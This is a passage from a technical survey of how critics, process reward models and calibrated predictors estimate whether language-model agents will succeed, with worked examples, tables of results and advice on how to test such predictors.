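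*Hista* uses the policy's internal activations instead of numbers. It finds the partial attempts at the same prompt that are most similar to a prefix and averages their outcomes, giving closer matches more weight. The table shows mean absolute errors for a 3-billion-parameter policy, again measured against 20 rollouts. Both methods and the group average use 40 attempts per prompt. The critic's scores are for data it has already trained on.

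| Estimator | Number-heavy maths | General maths | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| Critic | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| 1 rollout | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| 2 rollouts | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
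| 3 rollouts | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

Numca works well only where numbers mark progress. Hista is more accurate than the critic in all five fields and about as accurate as two new rollouts from the prefix, but its error is still large. Adding Hista to a variant of GRPO raised average benchmark scores by 0.5 to 1.6 points on five Qwen2.5 base models and lowered them by 0.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B.

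Both methods need many finished attempts at the same prompt. Reinforcement learning often produces these anyway, but they aren't available to a monitor watching an agent's first attempt to fix a new bug.

### Changing how the critic computes its estimate

Shan and colleagues let the critic write out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. The prompt states the policy's size and its recent average success rate, since the same prefix has different values under different policies. They first trained this *generative critic* on reasoning written by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for scores close to the actual outcomes.

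On problems like those in training, the generative critic's mean squared error against rollout values was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for an ordinary critic. The gap was larger on other data, with errors of 0.025 against 0.052 on a set of competition problems and 0.030 against 0.058 on science questions. In picking the best of eight possible next segments, the generative critic was right 33% of the time and the ordinary critic 20%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

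General ability was not enough for accurate prediction, since GPT-5 itself had an error of 0.129 when prompted with the same information about the policy. A strong model can judge whether a solution looks right and still be unable to predict how often a particular weaker model will finish it. The generative critic roughly doubled the compute for each training step, and the final policy averaged 51.9% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for PPO with an ordinary pretrained critic.

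TPPO changes the form of the estimate at little extra cost. It starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the change in the log-odds of success when the policy writes a token a:

log-odds(V_{t+1}) − log-odds(V_t) = log [P(a | success) / P(a | failure)]

Both probabilities are conditional on the current prefix. In the earlier example, the repair agent has a value of 0.6 and is equally likely to trace the bad data or patch the line that raised the error. Patching would lower the value to 0.3. The agent patches the line in 25% of the runs that eventually succeed and 87.5% of those that fail, a ratio of 0.286. Multiplying the current odds of success, 1.5, by this ratio gives odds of 0.43, or a probability of 0.3.

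The TPPO critic therefore outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability. It still learns only from final outcomes, so nothing guarantees that each number equals the true log ratio. With the policy held fixed, this design raised the critic's agreement with the direction of rollout changes from 50.7% to 52.7%. On changes more clearly distinguishable from sampling noise, agreement rose from 51.1% to 53.9%.

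That is barely better than chance, yet Wang and colleagues report gains of 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO in average maths scores for two models. Small improvements could add up over many tokens, or the new critic may help for some other reason, such as steadier training. The policy gains alone don't show that the critic tracks value well.

One option that takes less compute is to read the policy's own activations. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on these activations that was often more accurate than a separate critic as large as the policy. But the probe estimates V_0, the chance of success before an attempt begins. Its inputs include activations from a complete attempt, and its label is the success rate of *other* attempts at the same prompt. The probe is meant to provide a baseline for policy training without many attempts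 per prompt, and it does not address the problem of flat values within an attempt.

Better training may also improve ordinary critics more than the small experiments suggest. Shen and colleagues trained critics for models of up to 397 billion parameters. They pretrained the critics on answers from policies of different strengths, so that the data included more long, correct answers, and they kept the newly added output layer from dominating the early updates. With a 35-billion-parameter model, the critic's initial estimates followed the success rates of separate rollouts, and average benchmark accuracy was 80.5%, against 76.4% for a GRPO variant. In one example answer, the estimate rose when the model identified candidate values and again when it determined the requested term. That example is encouraging, but the comparison with rollouts covers only the start of each answer, where even a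 critic whose estimates barely change during an answer can do well.

### Estimates that change after the mistake

A critic's estimate may change only some time after the step that should have changed it. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a PPO critic's estimates along maths solutions by a 4-billion-parameter model. The estimate fell when the model ran into a contradiction, but not at the earlier error that caused it. It rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that had produced it. It also fell when the model resorted to guessing or used up its token budget with little progress.

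Wu and colleagues explain this by noting that a critic predicts the final result and does not judge the current step. That can account for some cases, because the true value should hardly fall after an error that the model usually catches. But when an error makes failure much more likely, the true value falls immediately, as it did by 0.99 in the example with x = 0, and a critic whose estimate stays high is wrong about the value. Wu and colleagues inspected examples without using rollouts to check which explanation applies to each.

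The same critic was much more reliable at the last token. On 100 very hard maths problems, of which the model solved 39%, the critic's estimates had a calibration gap of 0.06 and a Brier score of 0.141, compared with about 0.24 for a constant guess of 39%. The critic was poorly calibrated on factual questions, where the model was right 3% of the time and the gap was 0.67.

Because of this delay, stopping a run based on the estimate saves less computation. If the repair agent adopts a wrong diagnosis at step 20 and the critic's estimate falls only when a test contradicts that diagnosis at step 70, the agent has already worked on the wrong fix for 50 steps.

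## Process reward models: scoring steps and acting on the scores

Critics mainly help to train a policy, whereas developers mostly use process reward models after training, to score the steps of a solution as a model writes it. The scores can determine which partial solutions to extend, how many more to sample, or when to give up.

Early process reward models learned from human judgements. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023) collected about 800,000 labels from people who checked model-written maths solutions step by step. Such labels are slow and expensive to collect, so *Math-Shepherd* (2024) took its labels from rollouts instead. Its scores therefore estimated the chance of success rather than whether each step was correct.

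Using a step's correctness score as the probability of success overstates the chance of solving hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and begins by defining its variables properly. That step should get a correctness score near 1, but the chance of solving the problem is still about 0.05. A rule that stops runs scoring below 0.2 would let this one continue if it used the correctness score. Averaging correctness scores over a whole solution can also overstate the chance of success. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of 100 steps that each have a 99% chance of being correct. The average is 0.99, but the chance that all of them are correct is 0.37.

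The opposite mistake is to use rollout scores to find a faulty step. In Ding and colleagues' tests, these scores often pointed to the wrong step.

### Scoring progress

Values can also mislead when a system adds them up as rewards for individual steps. Suppose the repair agent can either patch a symptom or rewrite the faulty function. The patch works 60% of the time, whatever the agent does next. When the agent chooses the rewrite, it currently does a careful job 10% of the time, which always works, and a hasty one 90% of the time, which always fails. It chooses each option half the time, so its starting value is 0.35.

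| Path | Value after step 1 | Value after step 2 | Sum of values | Sum of changes in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Careful rewrite | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.65 |

An agent that maximises the sum of values would learn to patch, even though a careful rewrite always works. Summing the changes in value instead ranks the paths correctly, because that sum equals the final value minus the starting value, and every path has the same starting value.

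Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this works for the changes in value under any policy, even a bad one. They also construct a problem where maximising the sum of the values themselves loses at least a third of the highest possible reward. When the changes are estimated, the paper's bound on the loss grows in proportion to the number of steps.

*Process advantage verifiers*, which Setlur and colleagues introduced in 2024, combine position and progress. Lee and colleagues write the score of step i as

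score_i = V_i(π) + α × [V_i(μ) − V_{i−1}(μ)]

Here π is the policy that writes the solution, μ is a reference policy, and α sets the weight on progress. If μ solves the problem from almost any prefix, or from almost none, its value hardly changes from step to step and the progress term is close to zero. If μ is the same as π, the changes average to zero over π's own next steps, so the term only shows which steps are better than usual.

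Lee and colleagues trained reward models on plain rollout labels and on these combined scores, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the reference. The combined scores were no better at separating correct steps from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.757. On PRMBench, which tests for many kinds of step-level error, they reached 49.6, against 38.8 for the plain labels. When the reward models chose among answers to MATH500, a set of competition problems, the combined scores raised accuracy from 45.4% to 47.2%. Producing them took 2.38 times as many tokens as producing the plain labels. Lee and colleagues' own labels reached 58.8 on PRMBench, so a measure of progress doesn't have to come from rollouts.

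Progress scores are less useful for halting because a rise of 0.1 could take the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.8 to 0.9. The estimates are also noisy, since the difference between two averages of four rollouts has a standard error of about 0.35 when the values are near 0.5.

### Correcting scores that are too high

Park and colleagues compared the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with success rates in rollouts. On R1-Qwen-7B's solutions to problems from the AIME, a difficult competition, the scores had a mean squared error of 0.414, and overestimates accounted for 97% of it. Some of the reward model's training labels probably reflected whether a step was correct more than whether the solution would succeed, which may explain part of the error.

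To correct the scores, Park and colleagues sampled continuations from partial solutions to 500 other problems. They then used *quantile regression*, replacing the reward model's output layer with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The loss for the 10% quantile is 0.9 per unit of overestimate and 0.1 per unit of underestimate, so the best prediction is one that the true rate exceeds about 90% of the time.

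With the median as the estimate, the error for R1-Qwen-7B fell from 0.414 to 0.069 on AIME and from 0.148 to 0.083 on MATH500. Simpler methods such as temperature scaling apply the same adjustment to every score, so they can't correct a reward model whose scores are far too high on hard problems and about right on easy ones. The largest relative improvement was for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, where the error fell from 0.194 to 0.003, but that model solves only 0.4% of the problems, so always predicting zero would probably do about as well.

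A calibrated score can set the number of answers to sample. If each answer is right with probability p, the number needed for a probability C that at least one is right is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. With p = 0.3 and C = 0.99, we need 13 answers. If the reward model says 0.9 instead, the formula gives two, and the chance that at least one is right is only 51%. Park and colleagues therefore use the 10% quantile for p. With this choice, their theorem guarantees a success rate of roughly 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%, if there is no limit on N and the system can always recognise the right answer.

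In practice they capped N at 64 and let the original reward model choose the answer. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Model and problems | One answer | 64 answers | Uncalibrated rule | Calibrated rule | Share of the 64 answers the calibrated rule used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
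| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% | 96% |

The uncalibrated scores were so high that the rule sampled about one answer per question. The calibrated rule saved a lot on MATH500 but little on AIME, where it used 91–100% of the 64-answer budget across the six models, partly because it is designed to sample the most answers for problems that look nearly hopeless. Its accuracy on AIME ranged from nine points below to seven points above the accuracy with all 64 answers, probably because the benchmark has only a few dozen problems.

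The same rule can also apply to partial solutions. Beam search extends several partial solutions by one step in many different ways, scores the results and keeps the best. Park and colleagues used calibrated scores to decide how many next steps to try. With R1-Llama-8B on MATH500, this gave 85.4% accuracy using 40% of the usual generations, compared with 70.2% for the full search and 67.3% for a single answer. Surprisingly, less searching gave better results, possibly because trying more next steps gives the search more chances to pick one that the reward model overrates.

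Quantile regression requires choosing the levels in advance. It also fits each level separately, so the 60% quantile can come out below the 50% one. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, avoid both problems with *conditional optimal transport*. Optimal transport finds the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. For single numbers, this preserves their order, so the lowest tenth of one distribution moves to the lowest tenth of the other. Ma and colleagues trained a network to learn such a map from scores to success rates, given the reward model's internal activations for the prefix. The network's structure forces the map to be increasing, so the quantiles can't cross, and one trained network can give any quantile.

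On AIME, which was not used in training, this method cut the squared error by 66% on average, compared with 47% for Ma and colleagues' version of quantile regression. The comparison somewhat favours optimal transport, because Ma and colleagues used its mean as the estimate but used the median for quantile regression, and the mean minimises squared error. The remaining errors are large. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the error fell from 0.716 to 0.295, and nearly all of the remaining error was still overestimation. Park and colleagues started from 0.414 for the same reward model and policy, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable. With another reward model, ReasonEval-7B, calibration instead raised the error for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 from 0.143 to 0.216.

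Having the whole distribution helps when the chance of success, p, is uncertain. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and the target chance of getting at least one right answer is C = 0.9. Treating p as 0.5 leads to sampling four answers, which have only a 67% chance of including a right one. Ma and colleagues average the chance of success over the possible values of p, which in this example leads to sampling 16 answers.

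*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, from October 2026, introduces BayesianPRM, which combines several predictions of the same value. A small network, trained on held-out rollouts, weights each prediction by how reliable it is likely to be for a given prefix. BayesianPRM then multiplies each weight by exp(−prediction/β), which favours lower predictions. For example, with equally weighted predictions of 0.4 and 0.8 and β = 0.5, the weights become 0.69 and 0.31, and the final score is 0.52 instead of the plain average of 0.6.

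The paper presents this downward shift as a correction for using the reward model with a weaker policy than the one that produced its labels. But the shift depends only on how much the predictions differ from each other. If they are all 0.8, the score stays at 0.8 however weak the new policy is. If the new policy is stronger, the shift increases the error. Sampling rollouts from the new policy, as Park and colleagues do, addresses the problem more directly.

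On four benchmarks of problems with images, BayesianPRM had an average squared error of 0.173, compared with 0.209 for a standard process reward model. Using its scores to choose the best of 16 answers gave 56.5% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for the standard model and 54.3% for majority voting. About 85% of BayesianPRM's squared error still came from overestimation.

### When the scores steer generation

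As the three-letter example from Rohatgi and colleagues showed, small errors can add up when a system uses scores to choose every token. If the estimate is too high by a fraction ε whenever the latest letter is a, the system chooses a with probability of about ½ + ε/4 instead of ½. Over H letters, this adds about εH/4 extra a's, while the normal variation in their number is √H/2. The ratio is

(εH/4) / (√H/2) = ε√H/2

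With ε = 0.1, the excess grows from one standard deviation at 400 letters to about five at 10,000. To keep the distortion constant when the length quadruples, we would have to halve the error.

A delayed estimate can do more damage. In another of their examples, the system writes a string of 0s and 1s in which each digit should be a 1 with probability 0.73. The estimate at each point is the true value from one digit earlier. It is always within a factor of two of the current value, but it gives the same score to both possible next digits. The system therefore chooses them equally often, as if it had no estimate. A critic whose estimate falls only some time after a mistake would have a similar weakness as a guide.

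The delayed estimate does contain useful information, but about the previous digit. Rohatgi and colleagues use it by letting the system delete tokens as well as add them. If f is the estimate, the next move follows these rules:

- add token y with probability proportional to P(y) × f(prefix with y added), where P is the model's own probability;
- delete the latest token with probability proportional to f(current prefix).

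In the delayed example, the system deletes a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 about 41% of the time, so 1s tend to remain. More generally, overestimating a prefix makes the system enter it too often but also leave it more readily. If the true score is available for finished answers, these two effects cancel exactly in the long run, so finished answers appear in the right proportions and errors in scoring prefixes only slow the process down.

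The slowdown can be considerable because, even in an improved version, the number of moves grows roughly with the square of the length. Before constant factors, 20 steps take about 400 moves and 1,000 tokens take about a million. If the estimates are accurate only on average, or the final score is also an estimate, the guarantee is only that most answers from the target distribution remain reasonably likely.

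Rohatgi and colleagues tested the method with trained estimators. In the three-letter task, its answers were closer to the target distribution than those from ordinary guided generation, and the advantage was larger for longer strings. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a Python function, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, but made no clear difference to the types of test. The tasks were simple and the models small, and backtracking usually required extra computation.

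Errors also stop accumulating if the estimates are *consistent*, meaning that they are the exact values for some outcome, even if it's the wrong one. Guided generation then produces exactly the right distribution for that outcome, so the only error is the difference between that outcome and the intended one. Each consistent estimate must equal the average of the next estimates under the original policy. The three-letter estimates don't meet this condition, because after a b the next estimates average 5% more than the current one. Ordinary regression doesn't guarantee it either.

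### Whether training needs step labels

Several theoretical papers compare how many trajectories a learner needs to find a good policy when every step is labeled and when only final outcomes are labeled. Finding a good policy is harder than predicting how one fixed policy's runs will end, and outcomes are already the right labels for that prediction.

Jia and colleagues find that outcomes are nearly as good as step labels if the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, the learner works from a fixed dataset, and the data cover the states and actions that good policies use. They measure coverage by C, the largest ratio of how often a policy takes an action in a state to how often that state and action appear together in the data. The learner finds step rewards whose sums match the outcomes, then trains on those rewards. The error in a policy's estimated reward is at most proportional to √(H³C/n),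 for H steps and n trajectories, apart from a term for the complexity of the reward model.

This is surprising, because a reward model could score one step 0.5 too high and another 0.5 too low and still get every total right. But if many routes pass through the same state, the errors before that state must cancel the errors after it for nearly every combination of a route in and a route out. That is possible only if the total error before the state is nearly the same on every route.

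Text rarely has such shared states. Jia and colleagues note that when each state contains all the previous tokens, C becomes a ratio of probabilities for whole trajectories. If a better policy makes each of 100 tokens in an answer 10% more likely than the old policy did, the ratio is about 14,000. Their bound still holds, but it is of little use for language models that generate text token by token.

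Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that when the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, learning an H-step task from outcomes takes about H times as many trajectories as learning it from step labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. A 20-step task therefore needs roughly 20 times as many. They also show that the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially when a run succeeds only if every step does.

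For example, suppose opening a combination lock takes 20 steps, each with two options, one of them right, and the data come from random choices. Every option appears in about half of the trajectories, so coverage is excellent, but only about one trajectory in a million succeeds. With step labels, a few trajectories reveal the whole combination. This is a worst case. A model that already solves a problem 60% of the time gets plenty of information from outcomes.

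Learning from outcomes alone can take exponentially more samples than learning from step rewards, even for short tasks. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that collect their own data, and find that outcomes are enough under a similar coverage condition. But they also construct a two-step problem where the reward is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of d features. The number of samples needed to learn it grows exponentially in d with outcomes, but only as d² with step rewards. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a smaller gap for checking chains of reasoning in which no step is redundant. Step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of n/ln n for n steps, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

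Emadi instead assumes that each later step makes good and bad earlier work harder to tell apart, by at least a fixed factor η. The signal from a step then shrinks exponentially with its distance from the end, so outcomes give information about only roughly the last ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps, where n is the number of trajectories and Δ² is the strength of the signal. With 10,000 trajectories, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, this is 47 steps, and doubling the number of trajectories adds only about four more.

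If later steps obscure the effect of an early mistake this much, success is almost equally likely with or without the mistake. Outcomes are then weak evidence of whether the early step was correct, but a predictor of the outcome loses little accuracy by ignoring the mistake. Emadi suggests that this explains why critics give nearly constant estimates for early steps. It can't explain the cases where Li and colleagues saw rollout values jump while the critic's estimates hardly changed, because those steps did change the chance of success.

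## How to test a predictor of final outcomes

The right test of a predictor depends on the question we want it to answer.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Which tasks will this agent probably fail? | AUROC over all runs |
| Which attempts at the same task will fail? | Within-task AUROC |
| Do 80% of the runs with an estimate of 0.8 succeed? | Calibration gap at each step |
| How close are the estimates to the true values? | Brier or log score, compared with simple baselines |
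| Does stopping runs save more than it loses? | A trial of the stopping rule itself |

### Pairs within and between tasks

AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one. Some of these pairs come from the same task and the rest from different tasks. The overall figure is therefore an average of the figures for the two groups, weighted by their sizes. If w is the share of pairs from the same task, then

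AUROC (pooled) = w × AUROC (within tasks) + (1 − w) × AUROC (between tasks)

Suppose an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, succeeding eight times on the first task and twice on the second. A predictor uses each task's failure rate as the risk score for all of its runs, 0.2 for the first task and 0.8 for the second. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs.

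| Pairs | Number | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs from the same task | 2 × 8 + 8 × 2 = 32 | 16 (all ties, which count half) |
| Failure on the hard task, success on the easy one | 8 × 8 = 64 | 64 |
| Failure on the easy task, success on the hard one | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.80, although the within-task AUROC is 0.50. The figure between tasks is 64/68, or 0.94.

If every task has the same number of attempts, w equals the within-task share of the outcome variance divided by the number of tasks. Here, that is 0.64/2 = 0.32. With 500 tasks and the same variance share, it would be about 0.001. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use this split to study agents and found that w was below 0.0007 in all their coding data. At that weight, going from random to perfect ranking within tasks would directly add less than 0.0004 to the pooled AUROC, though the same information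 would probably also improve some comparisons between tasks. With only one attempt per task, w is zero, so a pooled AUROC cannot show on its own that a predictor has learned anything about individual attempts, as Bulut points out.

The test must also hold the model fixed. When Shi and Assunção compared different models' runs on the same issue, predicting from the model's name alone gave an AUROC of 0.72, while predictors that read the runs reached only 0.60 to 0.61. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.715 even when every task was assigned the same difficulty, because the scores included each agent's capability.

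Estimating a task's failure rate from its *other* runs biases comparisons within the task. On the task solved 8 times out of 10, a failed run would get a risk score of 1/9 and a successful run 2/9, because each score leaves out the run's own outcome. Every failure then gets a lower risk score than every success, so the within-task AUROC is 0. For comparisons within a task, all ten runs should get the same baseline score.

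Within-task AUROC also takes a lot of data to measure. If a predictor is guessing, its AUROC on one task with f failures and s successes has a standard deviation of

√((f + s + 1) / (12fs))

If a predictor is no better than chance, the standard error of its AUROC on one task with two failures and eight successes is 0.24. Averaging over 100 such tasks reduces this to 0.024, so even a test with 1,000 runs would reliably detect only a true AUROC of about 0.57 or more. Tasks that the agent always solves or always fails contribute nothing to the average.

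### Ranking, calibration and information

Recalibration can change the estimated probabilities a lot but barely change AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, recalibrated a confidence score based on the token probabilities in an agent's last step. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the calibration gap fell from 0.424 to 0.139, while AUROC went from 0.614 to 0.610. After recalibration, a rule such as "stop below 0.5" could lead to different decisions on many runs.

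Good calibration isn't enough either, as the constant guess for the Django tasks showed. To see what calibration measures miss, let c be the success rate among all prefixes that receive the estimate f. The Brier score then splits into three terms:

E[(Y − f)²] = E[(f − c)²] − Var(c) + Var(Y)

Calibration measures cover only the first term. The second term measures how well the estimates separate prefixes with different success rates. Suppose half of the prefixes have a value of 0.2 and half 0.8. Reporting the true values gives 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16, while always reporting 0.5 gives 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, although both have a calibration error of zero.

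Choosing a predictor by calibration alone can select a useless one. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to state its chance of success at every step of simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. Its answers tended to be higher in runs that failed, with an AUROC of 0.293. Recalibration could not reverse the order, so it mapped nearly all the answers to the same number. The calibration gap fell below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498 and the Brier score was 0.098, the same as for a constant guess. A predictor that used only the step number had a larger calibration gap of 0.009, but a better Brier score of 0.089 and an AUROC of 0.768.

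### Scoring every estimate in a run

Some measures first reduce the estimates from each step of a run to one number. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) use the last estimate, the average or the minimum. They then group runs by this number and compare its average in each group with the group's success rate, which gives the *trajectory calibration error*. A constant guess can score perfectly on this measure too.

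Reducing the estimates to one number is also a problem for the Brier score. In an example from Raghu and colleagues, a run has a value of 0.5 at step 1, then moves to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability at step 2. The best single prediction after step 2 is whichever value the run moved to.

| Number used | Result from the true values | False estimates that do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.7 or 0.3 | Anything at step 1, then 0.7 or 0.3 |
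| Average | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 |
| Minimum | 0.5 or 0.3 | 1, then 0.7 or 0.3 |

The false estimates score strictly better under the average or the minimum, so tuning a predictor on the average would train it to produce exaggerated estimates.

Raghu and colleagues' alternative, the *Trajectory Proper Score* (TPS), scores every estimate against the final outcome and then takes a weighted sum:

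TPS = w_1 S(f_1, Y) + w_2 S(f_2, Y) + … + w_T S(f_T, Y)

Here f_t is the estimate at step t, the weights are positive, and S is a *strictly proper* score, meaning that its expected value is highest only when the estimate equals the true probability. Examples are −(f − Y)² and the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Each term is highest on average at f_t = V_t, so the sum is highest only when every estimate is the true value. With the squared-error version, the expected loss from using other estimates is

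Σ w_t E[(f_t − V_t)²]

By default, the weights decline steadily over the run. For two steps they are 2/3 and 1/3, so exaggerating the step 2 predictions from 0.7 to 0.9 and from 0.3 to 0.1 worsens the score by ⅓ × 0.2² = 0.013. The same exaggeration improved the Brier score by 0.01 under the averaging method.

Raghu and colleagues tested the score on 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Gemma 4 31B estimated its chance of success at each step. Most of its estimates were 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, but only 44% of the runs succeeded. Recalibration mapped those three values to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. A rule that stops runs below 0.5 would have stopped almost none before recalibration and all afterwards. AUROC changed only from 0.623 to 0.611, and it changed at all only because they fitted separate corrections on two halves of the data.

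Recalibration improved the logarithmic TPS by 5.67, from −6.35 to −0.68. Much of that improvement comes from correcting answers of 1.00 in runs that failed. The logarithm would give each of these an infinite loss, so Raghu and colleagues cap probabilities at 0.999999, which limits the loss to 13.8. The squared-error version is less sensitive to the cap, and its average loss also fell, from 0.543 to 0.243. But always guessing the overall success rate had a loss of 0.247, so recalibration mostly corrected the scale of forecasts that contained little information.

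The guarantee behind TPS holds only if the weights don't depend on how the run turns out. In these experiments, the weights depend on each run's final length, which can bias the score in the same way that cutting each run at a random step biases a fitted predictor. Weights based on the step number and the maximum budget would avoid this.

### Runs cut off by a budget

When a run reaches its step limit, how to score it depends on the question. If the question is whether the agent will succeed within the limit, the run has failed and Y = 0. If we want to know whether it would have succeeded with more steps, the outcome is missing. Raghu and colleagues fill the gap with the value q at the cut-off point. Each estimate in the run gets the score

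q × S(f, 1) + (1 − q) × S(f, 0)

Finding q requires continuing the run. Researchers continued 87 runs past the agent's seven-step limit on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts. On average, 24% of the continuations succeeded. For 68% of the runs none did, and for 23% more than half did. With these values of q, the predictor's average logarithmic score was −0.574, compared with −0.469 when the researchers assumed that every cut-off run would have failed. The predictor's estimates for these runs were mostly low, so the assumption made it look better than it was.

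Leaving out cut-off runs also changes the result. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, 163 of 500 runs finished and 145 were cut off at the 30-step limit. The other 192 ended when the agent wrote output the software couldn't read. Raghu and colleagues excluded these because such an error is itself a sign that a run is going badly. With the same agent and predictor, the score was −0.816 on finished runs alone and −0.657 when the cut-off runs were counted as failures.

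Neither treatment works for runs that the monitor stopped, because its estimates determined which runs it stopped. A test should switch off the stopping rule or let a random sample of the flagged runs finish.

### Information from the future

Papers often test predictors at a fraction of each run's final length, such as halfway. This leaks information that a live monitor doesn't have, because the final length is unknown until the run ends. For example, if the limit is 50 steps and a run's halfway point is step 25, the run must have used all 50 steps, which usually means that it failed. On ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-9B, Lin and colleagues found that a predictor using only the step number had a Brier score of 0.168. Adding the final length lowered the score by about 0.165, almost to zero. Testing at fixed step numbers, or at fractions of the maximum budget, avoids the leak.

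Some runs end before the later checkpoints, and the remaining ones are a different and usually harder group. A change in AUROC between steps 5 and 20 may therefore come from the change in runs rather than from the predictor. To separate these effects, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also follow a fixed group of runs that all last at least ten turns. This shows how the signal develops within that group, but a monitor can't pick out the group at turn 2, when it isn't yet clear which runs will last that long.

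Pooling checkpoints gives long runs more weight. In Lin and colleagues' Llama experiment, 32% of the runs succeeded, but successful runs were shorter and supplied only 11% of the checkpoints. A predictor that estimates 0.11 at every checkpoint is therefore calibrated over the pooled checkpoints, but its estimate is far too low at the first step, where the success rate is 32%.

Pooling predictions across steps can also hide errors in opposite directions. When Qwen2.5-32B answered HotpotQA questions, its stated chance of success was 0.17 too low at step 1 and 0.32 too high at step 6. The stated chance hardly changed, from about 0.49 to 0.45, while the success rate among runs still going fell from 66% to 13%. Recalibrating on the pooled data reduced the overall calibration gap from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late errors almost as large as before. Reports should therefore give the signed calibration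 gap for each step.

All runs of a task should stay on the same side of the train-test split, so that memorising tasks can't improve the test score. The same applies to any split used to choose settings. If each task has ten runs and we randomly put 80% of all runs in the training set, a test run will have about seven other attempts at its task in training, on average. Splitting by prefix is worse, because the training set can contain another prefix of the same run, with the same label.

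Error bars should likewise come from resampling whole runs, or whole tasks if tasks have several runs, and refitting the predictor each time. For the recalibrated HotpotQA estimates, refitting widened the 95% interval for the calibration gap from 0.018–0.076 to 0.017–0.133.

### Whether calibration carries over to a new agent

A predictor trained on some agents may be badly calibrated on another. Cao (2026) tested this in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, using the design from *EarlyEval*. That design has one classifier for success and one for failure, and it stops a run when either is at least 95% confident. Cao used 4,989 runs by ten models on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, training the predictor on runs from nine models at a time and testing it on runs from the tenth.

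The predictor stopped 2,822 runs. On average, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.019 for predicted successes and 0.106 for predicted failures. The gap for failures depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, whose test runs all counted as successes, so all 25 failures predicted for that model were wrong. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the gap is about 0.042.

These averages hide a large error for GPT-5 mini. The predictor stopped 235 of the model's runs as successes, but only 78% of them succeeded, a gap of 0.186. Adjusting for the model's actual success rate reduced the gap only to 0.142, and this adjustment requires outcomes that a live monitor wouldn't have.

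The predictor differs slightly for each model tested. Cao therefore also left out each possible pair of models in turn, trained a predictor on the other eight, and applied it to both. After the adjustment for success rates, the median difference between the two models' gaps was 0.018 for predicted successes and 0.039 for predicted failures. Both were below 0.05, the threshold Cao had set in advance for evidence of a broad problem.

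Confidence was too high for GPT-5 mini's predicted successes (by a median of 0.138) and Claude Opus 4.6's predicted failures (by a median of 0.111), whichever model each was paired with. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975 increased the error for GPT-5 mini from 0.113 to 0.170. The pairings reuse the same test runs, so they are not independent confirmations. Cao also chose these two cases out of twenty because their errors were large, so the figures are probably somewhat inflated.

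Results on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, neither confirmed the errors nor ruled them out. The predictor never predicted success for GPT-5 mini at the 95% threshold. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicted 45 failures with a gap of 0.062, but the interval, −0.109 to 0.256, included zero.

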